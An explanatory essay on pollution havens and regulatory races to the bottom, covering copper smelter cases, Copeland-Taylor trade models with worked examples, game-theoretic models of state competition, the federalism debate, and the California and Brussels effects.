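# Pollution havens and regulatory races to the bottom

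## What pollution havens and races to the bottom are

A pollution haven is a place whose weak environmental rules attract polluting industry. A race to the bottom happens when governments loosen their rules in response to one another, to attract or keep industry, until the rules are weaker than their own residents would want. Behind both ideas is the worry that competition puts any firm or state at a disadvantage if it acts alone to protect something the market does not price. Economists and lawyers have argued since the 1970s about how true this is, and most of the argument has been about air pollution from factories.

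### A smelter on each side of a border

Most copper ore contains sulfur, and smelting it releases sulfur dioxide, a gas that irritates the lungs and aggravates asthma. A company can capture most of the gas by piping it from the furnaces to an acid plant, which turns it into sulfuric acid. In the 1980s, US smelting companies had to do this or something similar. *Environmental Aspects of Copper Production* (US Office of Technology Assessment, 1988) estimated the cost at 10 to 15 cents per pound of copper. American smelters captured about 90 percent of the sulfur that went into them, while smelters in Chile, Peru, Mexico, Canada, Zaire and Zambia captured between 0 and 35 percent.

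Douglas, Arizona, a town of about 14,000 on the Mexican border, lost its smelter in January 1987. The owner, Phelps Dodge, had fought environmentalists and officials for years, and finally said that the equipment to cut sulfur dioxide would cost more than the plant was worth. The smelter had 347 jobs and a payroll of $9 million a year, by far the largest in town, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Clean Air Costly for Arizona Town*. Across the border, a new smelter was running at Nacozari but had yet to start collecting sulfur, according to *Acid Rain and Smelter Agreement*, a study of the copper business in the two countries. The two governments had planned to close this gap. In 1985 they set a deadline of January 1988 for emission controls at three smelters in the area, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *U.S., Mexican Officials Sign Accord to Reduce Air, Sewage Pollution*.

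This may have been a pollution haven in part, but we can't tell from one town how much of the shift came from the rules. A plant closing in Arizona doesn't mean that it moved to Mexico. The American copper industry was shrinking at the time while the Mexican one was growing, and differences in pollution rules are only one possible reason. Phelps Dodge was also buying two-thirds of another smelter near Silver City, New Mexico, which was under the same federal law as Douglas.

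### What the market leaves out

Phelps Dodge paid for the ore, fuel and labor its Douglas smelter used, but not for the damage its emissions caused. A later federal study, *Public health assessment for petitioned Phelps Dodge Corp Douglas Reduction Works*, concluded that the smelter had helped to contaminate residential soil in Douglas with lead, and that the soil may have raised blood lead levels in children there and in Agua Prieta, the neighboring Mexican town. People valued clean air and soil, but these had no price, so the company could pollute them without paying. Economists call this an externality. A firm that installs filters voluntarily has higher costs than a rival that does not, and its customers get the same copper either way, so the usual remedy is a rule that makes every producer pay. But such a rule applies only within its own territory, so producers elsewhere can still avoid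 the cost.

Stringency is how strict the rules are in practice. Researchers usually judge it by abatement cost, which is what a firm spends to cut its pollution. Both are hard to measure. In *Unbundling the Pollution Haven Hypothesis*, the economist Scott Taylor (2004) describes Randy Becker's work on what American plants spent to control air pollution between 1979 and 1988. Even after Becker allowed for differences in federal, state and county rules, plants spent more where residents were richer and more of them owned their homes. Taylor infers that these communities get existing rules enforced more strictly. If so, the same written rule can cost plants more in one community than in another nearby.

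Abatement cost is also hard to measure. Most American smelting companies met the sulfur rules by replacing old furnaces with newer designs, which gave off gas that an acid plant could treat and were also more efficient. It is hard to say how much of the price of such a furnace is the cost of clean air and how much is ordinary investment. *Globalization and the Environment* (Copeland, Shapiro and Taylor, 2021), a long review of the field, describes this as a general problem with survey data on abatement costs.

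### Firms that move and governments that give way

The pollution haven claim is that firms move production to places with weak environmental rules. The race to the bottom claim is that governments weaken their rules to attract or keep firms. Either claim can be true on its own, though people often assume that each implies the other.

Firms can move to countries with lower pollution taxes even when no government is trying to undercut another. In a 1994 model by Brian Copeland and Taylor, a rich country and a poor one each tax pollution at the level that best suits their own people. The rich country's tax is higher because richer people will give up more income for clean air. Once the two trade freely, the dirtiest industries gather in the poor country and world pollution rises. Taylor points out that both countries still gain from the trade by their own standards, because pollution in the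 model harms only the country that emits it.

Governments can also relax environmental standards when hardly any firms would have moved otherwise. Engel (1997), in *State Environmental Standard-Setting*, surveyed American state regulators and compared their answers with studies of where companies build. Many states relaxed their standards to attract or retain industry, although the standards had little effect on where companies built. On that evidence, the states accepted dirtier air and were unlikely to gain much in return.

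The copper industry offers a recent example of a government easing a rule to keep a plant. In October 2025 President Trump exempted the smelter at Miami, Arizona, for two years from a 2024 rule that limited emissions of lead, arsenic, mercury and other poisons (Reuters, *Trump reverses Biden-era rules on copper smelters*, 2025). The proclamation, *Regulatory Relief for Certain Stationary Sources to Promote American Mineral Security* (White House, 2025), justifies the exemption partly by competition, on the grounds that only two primary copper smelters still operated in the country in 2024 and that the cost of the rule might close more and leave the United States dependent on foreign-controlled processing. It also cites a finding that the required technology did not exist in a commercially viable form. The exemption was one of many. Olalde (2026), in *Trump Exempted Some of the Nation’s Biggest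 Polluters From Air Quality Rules*, counted more than 180 facilities in 38 states and Puerto Rico with two-year reprieves from rules under the Clean Air Act, the main federal law on air pollution.

None of this required a smelter to leave. It is harder to say whether it was part of a race to the bottom. If the rule really was unworkable, a government with no foreign rivals would have relaxed it too, and competition explains little. If residents would have wanted the rule kept, and the administration dropped it only for fear of losing the plant, it was part of one.

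### The pollution haven effect and the pollution haven hypothesis

The claim about firms has a weak form and a strong form, and Taylor's main criticism of earlier research was that it confused the two.

A pollution haven effect occurs when tighter rules in one place reduce its exports of dirty goods or increase its imports of them. Copeland and colleagues extend the idea to investment by suggesting that stricter rules may also discourage foreign companies from building there. The pollution haven hypothesis is the bolder claim that lowering trade barriers shifts dirty industry from countries with strict rules to countries with weak ones, which usually means from rich countries to poor ones. It concerns a change in trade between countries whose rules already differ, whereas the effect concerns a change in the rules themselves.

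A pollution haven effect can occur even where the pollution haven hypothesis is false. Suppose, for example, that two countries smelt copper, and that regulation adds 12 cents a pound to smelters' costs in the strict country and nothing in the lax one. Smelting needs a lot of capital, which is plentiful in the strict country, and this saves its smelters 20 cents a pound, so they are 8 cents cheaper overall. When the two countries open their borders, smelting moves towards the strict country, contrary to the hypothesis. If the strict country then tightens its rules so that they cost 15 cents, its advantage shrinks to 5 cents, and its least competitive smelters, perhaps those far from a mine, lose business to the lax country. That loss is a pollution haven effect. The direction of trade would reverse only if the rules cost more than 20 cents.

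So the effect is necessary for the hypothesis but not sufficient. If rules moved no production at all, they could not be what sends dirty industry abroad. But rules are one cost among many, and differences in wages, capital, ore, transport and technology may outweigh them. Finding no effect therefore refutes the hypothesis. Finding a small effect is, in Taylor's view, good reason to doubt it, since larger forces probably outweigh a small one. A researcher who finds a large effect still has to show that it outweighs everything else.

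The reverse inference is just as unsafe. Dirty industry may cluster in countries with weak rules because something else attracts it there. Copeland and colleagues allow that freer trade might concentrate polluting industry in these countries even if the weak rules merely coincided with whatever attracted it. In that case, tightening the rules would do little to drive the industry out.

### Leakage, dumping and three ways that pollution changes

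Leakage is the share of a local cut in pollution that is offset by a resulting rise elsewhere. If a country's steelworks emit 100 tonnes less carbon dioxide after a new tax, and foreign steelworks emit 30 tonnes more as a result, leakage is 30 percent. How much this matters depends on the pollutant. Sulfur dioxide does most of its harm near the chimney, so when a smelter moves, most of the harm shifts to other people. Carbon dioxide has the same warming effect wherever it is emitted. The Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, bound only richer countries. Copeland and colleagues note that if those countries had met their targets simply by importing energy-intensive goods from countries without targets, global emissions would not have fallen.

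In a race to the bottom, governments set weaker standards than their own residents would choose, because each hopes to attract or keep mobile firms. Weak rules alone are not a race to the bottom, since sensible governments may choose different standards for other reasons. The New York University law professor Richard Revesz (1997) gives several in *The Race to the Bottom and Federal Environmental Regulation*. Citizens in some places may care more about the environment than those in others. A strict limit protects more people in a crowded district than in a sparsely populated one. A factory just upwind of a mountain does more damage than the same factory on a plain.

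Revesz also distinguishes the race to the bottom from pollution that crosses state lines. A state whose smoke drifts next door keeps the jobs and passes on part of the harm, so it will permit too much smoke even if no firm threatens to leave. After the Clean Air Act of 1970 set limits on pollution in the surrounding air, many plants met them by building taller smokestacks. These harmed people downwind but were not the result of a race to the bottom. The country had two stacks above 500 feet in 1970 and more than 180 by 1985.

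Economists call the shortfall in regulation that such a race would leave "environmental dumping". Taylor defines it as regulation less strict than it would be if governments were not acting strategically towards one another. Each government picks its best policy given what the others do, and pollution ends up higher than if they had set their policies together. The Prisoner's Dilemma is a simple case. Calling regulation environmental dumping is a criticism, since every government could do better by agreement. The pollution haven hypothesis is only a prediction about where dirty goods will come from, and leaves open whether anybody is worse off.

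When trade or growth changes a country's pollution, economists split the change into three parts:

- The scale effect comes from producing more or less in total.
- The composition effect comes from producing a different mix of clean and dirty goods.
- The technique effect comes from producing the same goods more cleanly or more dirtily.

Pollution havens change the composition of economies, as one country shifts from smelters to offices and another from offices to smelters. Adding an acid plant to clean up a smelter, by contrast, is a change in technique. The distinction matters when explaining a fall in emissions. Sulfur dioxide emissions from American copper, lead and zinc smelters fell by 75 percent between 1970 and 1984, and GAO, the auditing office of Congress, estimated that 56 percent of the reduction came from lower output. Better controls account for the rest. These figures do not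 show whether all the lost output moved abroad.

### Where the worry came from

Around 1970 many Americans thought the states had failed badly to protect the environment. In 1996 the legal scholar Peter Swire listed the race to the bottom, the idea that states left alone would lower their standards to attract industry, among the main arguments for moving environmental regulation to the federal government. Federal minimum standards became the core of American environmental law, and Revesz became known in this debate for denying that the race justified them.

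The international version came later. Economists had written about trade and pollution since the 1970s, but the subject drew little attention until the early 1990s, when the United States, Canada and Mexico negotiated the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA). Critics forecast an environmental disaster for Mexico and a jobs disaster for the United States and Canada. The fear had some basis. Copeland and colleagues calculate that in 2009 about 22 percent of the output of the world's five dirtiest industries was traded internationally, compared with about 5 percent for the five cleanest, so the industries with the most to gain from weak rules are also among those most exposed to foreign rivals.

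### What kind of evidence bears on which claim

The claim about firms is easier to test, because there are records of plants, exports and investments. Within the United States, areas whose air breaks a federal standard face stricter rules than others, so economists can compare similar plants under the two regimes. This comparison gives good evidence on the pollution haven effect, though a plant that moves from one American county to another has not gone abroad. Trade and investment data cover moves between countries, but governments may set their rules in response to the same trade that economists want to explain. Company accounts show whether clean-up costs are large enough to make firms move. Emissions accounts help distinguish a country that improved its factories from one that began to import its dirty goods, and Europe's carbon price allows a test of leakage. Testing the pollution haven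 hypothesis requires a case in which trade barriers fell, which is why economists have studied Mexico before and after NAFTA so much. Exports of hazardous waste and worn-out ships test the claim where it is most likely to hold, because the cost of safe disposal is a large part of what the seller avoids.

Theoretical models can identify the conditions under which competing governments would set their rules too low. Finding out whether those conditions hold requires studying whether states loosen their rules when their neighbours do, and what officials say about their reasons. Records of companies threatening to leave are also evidence, because a government may drop a rule over a threat that the company never meant to carry out. Data on where factories went are of little use here, because a government that weakened its rules may have kept all its factories.

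## Trade models of where dirty industry goes

The pollution haven hypothesis owes its modern form to the model of a rich and a poor country outlined earlier, which Copeland and Taylor (1994) presented in *North-South Trade and the Environment*, a paper inspired by the debate over NAFTA. Taylor describes it as the first to link a country's income to the strictness of its environmental rules, and those rules to its trade and pollution. The basic version deliberately gives countries no reason to trade except their different environmental rules. It therefore shows what such differences would do on their own, and much of the later theory adds back something it left out.

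### A rich North and a poor South

The model has two countries, North and South, and one factor of production, human capital, which is roughly labor adjusted for skill. North has much more of it and so is richer. Firms can make many goods, ranging from very clean to very dirty. Each government sets its pollution tax so that the income from one more unit of pollution equals the harm it does to residents. North's tax is higher because North is richer.

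Firms can respond to the tax by cleaning up. Copeland and Taylor (2001), in *International Trade and the Environment*, work through this step for a slightly larger model. Take a firm that could make F units of output and would release F units of pollution in doing so. If it diverts a share θ of its capital and workers to abatement, its output falls to (1 − θ)F and its emissions fall to (1 − θ)^(1/α) × F, where α is a number between 0 and 1. With α = 0.3, a firm that gives up a tenth of its output cuts its emissions by 30 percent. Eliminating θ gives

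x = z^α × F^(1−α)

where x is output and z is emissions. Pollution now looks like an ingredient that the firm buys by paying the tax. As long as the tax is high enough to make abatement worthwhile, the firm spends the fraction α of its revenue on pollution, whatever the rate. If the tax doubles, emissions per dollar of output halve. Dirty goods are those with a high α.

A version with two goods, a dirty one with α = 0.3 and a clean one with α = 0.1, illustrates the effect of trade. North's income is 80 and South's is 20, and people everywhere spend half their income on each good. In the model the tax rises in proportion to income, so North charges 0.8 per unit of pollution and South charges 0.2. Before trade, Northern firms make 40 of each good and pay 0.3 × 40 + 0.1 × 40 = 16 in tax, so they emit 16 / 0.8 = 20 units of pollution. Southern firms make 10 of each good and pay 4 in tax, so they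 also emit 4 / 0.2 = 20 units. North produces four times as much but pollutes a quarter as much per dollar, so the scale and technique effects cancel.

When the border opens, South's low tax gives it an advantage in the dirty good, so it switches to making only that. North makes all 50 of the clean good that the world wants and the remaining 30 of the dirty good. If incomes and taxes stay as they were, North's pollution falls to 17.5 units and South's rises to 30, and the world total goes from 40 to 47.5. The total rises even though neither government has changed its rules, because some production has moved from a country where a dollar's worth of dirty goods releases 0.375 units of pollution to one where it releases 1.5.

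Both countries are still better off. North gets cheaper dirty goods and cleaner air. South's air gets worse, but its government allows another unit of pollution only when the extra income is worth at least as much to its people as the harm. This result depends on the government counting all the harm. If it ignores the people living near the plants, trade could easily make the country worse off.

North's assured gain from trade also depends on pollution staying where it is emitted. Copeland and Taylor's *Trade and transboundary pollution* extends the model to pollution that affects everyone, such as carbon dioxide. Dirty industry still moves South and world pollution still rises, but North now suffers from the increase too, so it may not gain from trade. The prediction about trade reverses if the pollution comes from using a good, as with cars, because strict rules then give a country an advantage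 in exporting dirty goods.

### Taylor's chain, and where it can break

Taylor later divided the pollution haven argument into links. A country's characteristics, such as its technology and its stocks of skill and capital, determine its income, which determines how strict its environmental rules are. The rules raise production costs, more for dirty goods than for clean ones. Costs determine trade and foreign investment, which change pollution, prices and incomes. These changes feed back into the rules. He used this scheme to organize a volume of new papers, most of which questioned one of the links.

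The link from income to rules depends on a government that acts for identical citizens, but real governments face lobbies. In Fredriksson and Mani's model, owners of dirty plants bribe a regulator for weaker rules. If freer trade shrinks their industry, they have less reason to bribe and the rules get stricter. In Elbers and Withagen's model, skilled workers can emigrate. Lax rules attract them with higher pay, but the resulting pollution drives some of them away, so a government gains less from being lax. In Wu's model, if North knows how dirty each of its firms is and South does not, dirty production is spread more evenly than the hypothesis predicts, and in some cases North produces more than South.

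Taylor calls the link from rules to costs one of the least contentious. Models in which it does not hold rely on some other market failure. McAusland models an input, such as a solvent, that factories in both countries buy. Dirtier versions work better, but any version is cheaper to make in bulk. If the strict country is a large enough market, its standard makes the clean version so cheap that foreign factories choose it too, even though their own rules do not require it. If foreign factories are worse at using the clean version, the standard raises their costs more than it raises costs in the strict country, which then exports more. Golombek and Hoel point to research that crosses borders. If firms in lax countries can adopt cleaner methods developed elsewhere, a large difference in rules produces a smaller difference in costs.

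The link from costs to trade is the most open to doubt, because environmental rules are only one source of cost among many. Even a clear relationship between costs and imports can mislead. Regibeau and Gallegos describe a government that wants its domestic firm to adopt a costly clean technology and whose only policy tool is a tariff. The government would set a higher tariff to protect a clean firm than a dirty one, so the firm adopts the technology to get the extra protection. If the government instead commits itself to free trade, the firm stays dirty and imports are high. An economist comparing the two cases would find high clean-up costs alongside low imports, the opposite of what a pollution haven should produce, even though the tariff, not the clean-up costs, kept imports out.

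Trade may not raise pollution in the South even if the South specializes in dirty goods. In Di Maria and Smulders's model, trade changes what Northern firms invent, and some of these inventions spread to the South. They can keep pollution there from rising, although they are not always clean. Trade may also raise Southern incomes enough to bring stricter rules. Copeland and Taylor (2003), in *Trade, Growth and the Environment*, find the evidence that higher incomes improve the environment quite convincing, and see strong signs that stricter regulation is the reason. They know much less about when this is enough to offset the growth of dirty industry.

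### Where capital is plentiful

The 1994 model has only one factor of production, so it leaves out how much capital a smelter or an oil refinery needs. Copeland and colleagues note that dirty industries use more capital and energy than services do. In Heckscher-Ohlin, a standard model of trade, countries export goods that make heavy use of the resources they have in plenty. This leads to the factor endowment hypothesis, that freer trade sends dirty industry to countries with plentiful capital, which are mostly rich and so mostly have strict rules.

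Copeland and Taylor (1997), in *A Simple Model of Trade, Capital Mobility, and the Environment*, put both forces into one model. The dirty good needs capital and the clean good needs labor. North is richer than South and also has more capital per worker, so its pollution tax makes dirty goods expensive to produce while its cheap capital makes them cheap. North exports the clean good, as the pollution haven hypothesis predicts, only if

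τ/τ* > [(K/L) / (K*/L*)]^((1−α)(1−β)/(β−α))

Here τ and τ* are the pollution taxes in North and South, K/L and K*/L* are their amounts of capital per worker, and α and β are now the pollution shares of the clean and dirty goods.

With the shares used earlier, 0.1 and 0.3, the exponent is 3.15, so a modest advantage in capital can offset a large difference in rules. If North has 1.5 times as much capital per worker as South, it exports the clean good only if its tax is more than 3.6 times South's. The fourfold tax in the earlier example is therefore enough, but it would be far too low if North had twice as much capital per worker, because the tax would then have to be almost nine times South's.

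In between, when the North has about 1.55 times the South's capital per worker, its cheaper capital exactly offsets its fourfold pollution tax. Both countries then make the two goods in the same proportions and have no reason to trade, so each still emits 20 units of pollution, as it did before the border opened. Strict rules still raise costs for Northern firms, and scarce capital still raises them for Southern firms, but neither effect would be visible in the trade figures.

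With twice the capital per worker, North exports the dirty good. Its pollution rises slightly and South's falls. The world total drops from 40 units to just over 39 because the dirty industry has moved to the country that runs it more cleanly. The drop is small because North's tax still offsets much of its capital advantage.

These results assume that capital stays at home. Strict rules lower the return on capital in North, so investors who can invest abroad move some of it South. Copeland and Taylor show that, as long as both countries keep both industries, capital flows until returns and pollution taxes are equal everywhere, and world pollution goes back to its level before trade. If North had been exporting the dirty good, free movement of capital cancels the environmental gain from trade. They think this case may be the realistic one for developing countries, and that worries about mobile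 capital deserve close attention.

In *Is Free Trade Good for the Environment?*, Antweiler, Copeland and Taylor (2001) looked for the net result in measurements of sulfur dioxide in the air. They found that trade's effect on the mix of goods countries made changed concentrations only slightly. The scale and technique effects together reduced pollution, and they concluded that freer trade appeared to be good for the environment. The small change from the mix of goods is what one would expect if rules and capital pull in opposite directions, though it would also appear if neither mattered much. Taylor notes that the result is inferred from air quality, not observed directly in trade. It also concerns only one pollutant.

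### Why some plants leave and most stay

In the earlier copper example, only the least competitive smelters lost business when the strict country tightened its rules. How many plants leave depends on how widely their costs differ. Suppose the average plant in a chemical industry would save 2 percent of its unit cost under South's weaker rules but saves 5 percent in North because capital is cheaper there, a net advantage of 3 percent for North. That advantage varies by plant, since one may be next to a Northern port while another sells mostly to Southern customers. Suppose also that North has 120 plants, with net advantages spread evenly from 0 to 6 percent.

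North then tightens its rules, which adds half a percentage point to every plant's costs. The 10 plants whose advantage was smaller than that move South, and the other 110 stay. An economist comparing the industry before and after would find a pollution haven effect, since the rules caused about 8 percent of the plants to leave.

As with copper, freer trade would still not move the industry as a whole to South, because North remains the cheaper place for most plants. Copeland and Taylor therefore see strong theoretical support for the pollution haven effect but quite weak support for the pollution haven hypothesis.

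The 8 percent in this example depends on how many plants were already close to leaving. The same half a point could move most of the plants in an industry whose costs are almost the same in both countries, but might move none in an industry that has to be near its ore. A study of one industry, or of one modest change in the rules, is therefore a poor guide to the effect of a much larger change.

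## Models of governments competing for industry

In the basic trade models, each government ignores what other governments do. A race to the bottom can start only if governments pay attention to each other's rules, because a weaker rule might win a factory from a neighbor. Whether the rules end up too weak depends largely on what a government gains by winning the factory, and economists have built models with opposite results.

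### Two states and a dilemma

The usual argument treats states as players in a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player's best choice leaves both worse off. Suppose two identical states each have industry worth 4 to their residents in wages and taxes. Strict rules keep the air clean, while lax rules allow pollution whose harm residents value at 2. If only one state relaxes its rules, industry worth 3 moves there from the other.

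If only one state relaxes its rules, it has industry worth 7 and harm of 2, leaving it with 5. Its strict rival keeps industry worth only 1. If both relax, no firm has a reason to move, so each state gets 4 − 2 = 2. The table gives State A's result first in each pair.

| | State B strict | State B lax |
|---|---|---|
| **State A strict** | 4, 4 | 1, 5 |
| **State A lax** | 5, 1 | 2, 2 |

If State B is strict, State A gets 5 by relaxing its standards and 4 by keeping them strict. If B is lax, A gets 2 by relaxing and 1 by staying strict. Relaxing is better for A either way, and the same is true for B, so both relax and get 2 each, although they would get 4 each if both stayed strict. The factories stay where they were, and the air is dirtier. A federal minimum standard would prevent this by removing the lax option, but a promise to stay strict would not, because each state would gain by breaking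 it.

Both states relax when the industry a state would gain by relaxing alone (the prize, here 3) is bigger than the harm to its own residents (the home damage, here 2). With a prize of 1, a state that relaxed alone would end up with 4 + 1 − 2 = 3, less than the 4 it had, so both would stay strict.

### Why small places might choose well

The economist Charles Tiebout argued in 1956 that competition between local governments can work like a market. If people can move freely among many towns with different taxes and services, each person can settle where the mix suits them best. The argument needs strong assumptions, and *Environmental Federalism* (Millimet 2014) lists seven.

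Oates and Schwab's *Economic Competition Among Jurisdictions* (1988) applied similar reasoning to factories. Its model has many small jurisdictions, each with identical residents who live, work and vote there and do not move. Capital goes wherever it earns most after tax, and it raises wages because better-equipped workers produce more. Each jurisdiction sets a tax on capital and a limit on emissions, and its pollution causes harm only within its borders.

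Leaving out the cost of public services, residents' income per worker comes to

income = f(k, e) − r × k

where f is output per worker, k is capital per worker, e is the emissions that the jurisdiction allows per worker, and r is what capital can earn elsewhere in the country. Residents get whatever output remains, as wages or as tax revenue, after the owners of capital have taken r on each unit. The jurisdiction is too small to change r.

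If a government taxes capital at a rate t, firms stop investing once another unit would add only r + t to output, where r is the return capital can earn elsewhere. Residents would gain t from each further unit, so they do best by lowering the tax to zero, where that gain disappears. (Firms still pay for the roads and police they use, so the tax is zero only after subtracting those charges.) The last unit of capital then adds r to output, all of which goes to its owners. Residents gain nothing from attracting another unit, so governments lack the incentive to undercut one another that creates the Prisoner's Dilemma.

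The jurisdiction still allows some pollution, because looser limits let its workers and machines produce more. Suppose one more ton of emissions would raise wages in a county by $50 but do its residents $60 of harm. The county refuses the extra ton, which is also the right decision for the country, since nobody outside the county breathes the smoke.

### How a tax on capital brings the race back

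Now suppose that the county pays for its schools by taxing factories, because it has no good way to tax residents directly. Allowing the extra ton would also attract machinery that brings in $20 more in tax than its services cost. The county now counts $70 of gains against $60 of harm, and allows the ton. But another county loses the machinery and the $20. If every county makes the same calculation, no machinery moves, and competition for tax revenue recreates the dilemma, with each county accepting $60 of harm for $50 of output.

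A county that subsidizes industry makes the opposite mistake. If the extra ton would raise wages by $75 but attract machinery that costs the county $20 in net subsidies, the county counts a gain of only $55 and turns down pollution worth allowing. According to Revesz, the evidence is mixed on whether American states and localities tax or subsidize capital on balance.

The model also depends on jurisdictions being small. A large country can shift the return on capital everywhere. A large lender gains from a high return, so it has a reason to keep its rules lax and the demand for capital strong, while a large borrower has a reason to be strict. According to Petchey's *Environmental Standards in a Large Open Economy*, an efficient outcome in such an economy requires a nonzero tax on capital.

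Oates (2001), in *A Reconsideration of Environmental Federalism*, cites a simulation by Ian Parry of how much damage a race would do. In it, regional governments can tax only mobile capital, so they compete their tax rates down. The loss was typically less than 3 percent of revenue. Parry modeled taxes, though, and Oates knew of no direct estimate for environmental rules.

### The quarrel over federal minimum standards

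In 1992 Revesz used Oates and Schwab's result to attack the main legal argument for federal minimum standards, and he restates the case in *Federalism and Environmental Regulation* (1997). He compares a state to a seller that offers firms the right to locate there, at the price of obeying its rules and paying its taxes. Most people think competition among sellers of ordinary goods is healthy, so anyone who thinks competition among states is harmful should explain the difference. One difference is that a company that keeps selling below cost goes bankrupt, while a state that neglects its residents' health carries on. Revesz answers that a state could neglect them just as easily if no firm could move, so he blames the state's politics rather than competition.

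He accepts that competition can go wrong in particular cases. But it can make rules too strict as well as too lax, and where they are too strict, the remedy would be a federal maximum. He also argues that a federal minimum may only move the competition elsewhere. Suppose State A has weak pollution rules and strong worker safety rules, State B has the reverse, and firms find both equally attractive. A strict federal pollution standard raises costs only in State A, which can keep its firms by weakening worker safety. If Congress then sets safety rules as well, the states can compete on consumer law, and after that on taxes.

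The legal scholar Daniel Esty found this unconvincing. He argued that environmental harm is unusually hard to measure and sometimes irreversible, so pushing the competition into fields where costs and benefits are easier to compare would be a gain. Revesz replied that uncertainty can make a Prisoner's Dilemma less severe as well as more severe. That is true in theory, but it does not show that accepting weaker consumer law in exchange for cleaner air would be a bad trade.

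The phrase "race to the bottom" combines two claims, that competition makes rules laxer and that this is bad. Swire (1996) separates them in *The Race to Laxity and the Race to Undesirability*. On Swire's reading, Revesz agrees that rules get laxer and denies only that this does harm. Swire thinks it often does, because real officials, unlike those in the model, have to guess how many factories a weaker rule will attract, how much wages will rise, how much pollution will follow and how residents would weigh the higher wages against the pollution.

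When a state has to guess how much to ask of a company, its guesses probably favor the company, which knows its likely profits better than the state knows the value of cleaner air. If the state asks too much, the company goes elsewhere, but if it asks too little, the company accepts at once and the state does not learn that it could have had more.

Saleska and Engel (1998), in *Facts Are Stubborn Things*, had a more basic objection. They argued that Revesz had described both a Prisoner's Dilemma and a competitive market without giving any reason to think that states behave more like the market, and that only evidence could settle the question. Engel had already concluded from her survey that a race existed and that federal law was justified, though she preferred standards set by groups of neighboring states. Revesz answered that relaxing a rule does harm only if the rule was not already too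 strict.

Oates, whose model Revesz had relied on, judged the theory inconclusive. It does not support a general presumption for or against the states, because the gains from attracting industry and the local damage from pollution vary by industry and place.

### When the prize outweighs the damage

Several common conditions reduce the damage a state suffers from relaxing its rules or increase the prize. One is pollution that crosses the border. If half the harm in the two-state example falls on the other state, a state that relaxes its rules suffers only 1 of the 2, so it gains from any prize above 1. If both relax their rules, each suffers 2, because it also breathes half of the other's smoke. Revesz accepts that such spillovers justify federal action, but only to limit what crosses the border. Oates considers cross-border pollution the most common kind. Carbon dioxide is the extreme case,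 because a state suffers almost none of the harm its own emissions cause.

In Oates and Schwab's model, capital arrives in small amounts, the last of which brings residents no extra benefit. A large plant such as a car factory arrives whole or not at all, and may be worth a great deal to the town that gets it. If several states want the same factory, its owner can play them off against each other. Revesz concedes that a firm with this kind of market power can obtain rules that are too lax, but notes that a state with market power can impose rules that are too strict. For example, a state with the only good harbor on a coast could make firms accept rules stricter than its residents' health requires. Revesz also cites work by Markusen, Morey and Olewiler, which finds that when large-scale production is cheaper, competition can produce rules that are too lax or too strict, depending on the costs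 of running a firm, building a plant and transporting goods.

Officials may also count jobs more heavily than health. Swire's explanation is that the cost of a new filter falls immediately, in dollars, on a few firms that know they will bear it, while the benefit arrives over years as a slightly lower risk of illness for many people, most of whom will never know they gained. The firms therefore lobby harder, and a governor can take credit for a new factory long before anyone falls ill. Suppose the prize in the two-state example is only 1.5. Residents would be better off if their state stayed strict, but a governor who counts industry double values the prize at 3 and relaxes the rules.

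Revesz doubts that the federal government would do better, since the same firms lobby there too. He argues that environmental groups may even be weaker nationally, because members in Massachusetts may care most about air and members in Colorado about water. Swire responds that disasters sometimes let the public prevail over industry, and that national news coverage makes this more likely in Congress. Congress passed the Clean Water Act of 1972 after the Cuyahoga River in Ohio caught fire, and the Oil Pollution Act of 1990 after the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill.

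States can race to relax their rules even if no firm would move. In that case, a state that relaxed its rules alone would cut its own payoff from 4 to 2. But if officials in both states believe that industry worth 3 is ready to leave, both relax their rules, and each loses 2 without gaining any industry. Swire suggests that officials' beliefs about whether firms would move may matter more than whether they actually would.

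### Places that refuse unwanted plants

Local governments also compete to keep some facilities out. Suppose that a new dump would save the other towns in a region 5 in total, and would bring its host town jobs worth 1 and a stench that does harm worth 3. The region would gain 3 overall, but the host would lose 2, so every town refuses. This is the "not in my back yard" (NIMBY) problem, which Swire calls the race to the bottom in reverse. The usual politics are also reversed, because the people harmed live close together, know they are affected and can easily organize. The other towns could solve the problem by paying the host more than 2.

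The same town may therefore welcome a smelter, because the wages are an obvious benefit to residents, but oppose a dump, because most of the benefit goes to people elsewhere.

### Large markets that pull standards up

The models of small jurisdictions with lax rules leave out customers. A government with a large market can set rules for the goods sold there, and foreign producers must meet them or give up the sales. The political scientist David Vogel named this the California effect, after the state's car emission rules. The Clean Air Act of 1970 let California set stricter limits than the rest of the country. In 1990 Congress tightened the national limits to California's level and allowed the state to go further. In 1994 twelve eastern states and the District of Columbia announced they would follow California's newer rules.

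Manufacturers often meet the strict market's standard everywhere because making two versions is expensive. Suppose a carmaker sells 4 million cars a year outside the strict market, the cleaner exhaust system costs $100 more per car, and keeping a separate dirty version would cost $500 million a year. Fitting the cleaner system to those 4 million cars would cost $400 million, so the company makes only the clean version. If the system cost $300 more per car, the company would make both versions.

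Vogel adds two political reasons. Companies that already meet a strict rule lose little if other governments adopt it, and may gain if their rivals find it harder to meet. Once cars that meet the rule are on the road, manufacturers elsewhere can no longer argue that it is impossible to meet. Some of this may be protectionism, with consumers paying more so that local producers face less competition.

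The legal scholar Anu Bradford described a similar pattern for the European Union in 2012 and named it the Brussels effect. In her account, the effect depends on a large market, regulators who can enforce strict rules, customers who cannot easily buy elsewhere, and production that companies cannot cheaply split between markets. Companies that adopt the European rule worldwide may then press their own governments to impose it on local competitors.

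Swire emphasizes that this covers little of environmental law. California can test a car's emissions, but it cannot tell from a sheet of copper how much sulfur the smelter released. It has no authority over smokestacks in Nevada, and American courts have repeatedly struck down taxes that single out goods from other states. So the effect works for products but mostly fails for factories, which are the subject of the race to the bottom. Even for products, it weakens when buyers can easily shop across a border, as in Delaware. California's rules also depend on federal permission, and in June 2025 President Trump signed resolutions canceling it for the state's latest car and truck standards.

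### What the data should show

The models make different predictions about where rules will be weak and when they will change.

| Model | What should appear in the data |
|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | States loosen rules when rivals do, but do not tighten them when rivals tighten. None goes beyond a federal minimum. |
| Oates and Schwab | Rules vary with residents' wishes and with local harm, and are no weaker where firms can easily leave. |
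| Taxes on capital | Rules are laxer where governments rely more on taxing business. |
| Spillovers | Pollution is heavier near borders where the wind carries it away. |
| Industry influence | Rules are lax even for firms that cannot move, such as mines. |
| California effect | Product rules converge on those of the strictest large market, while factory rules do not. |

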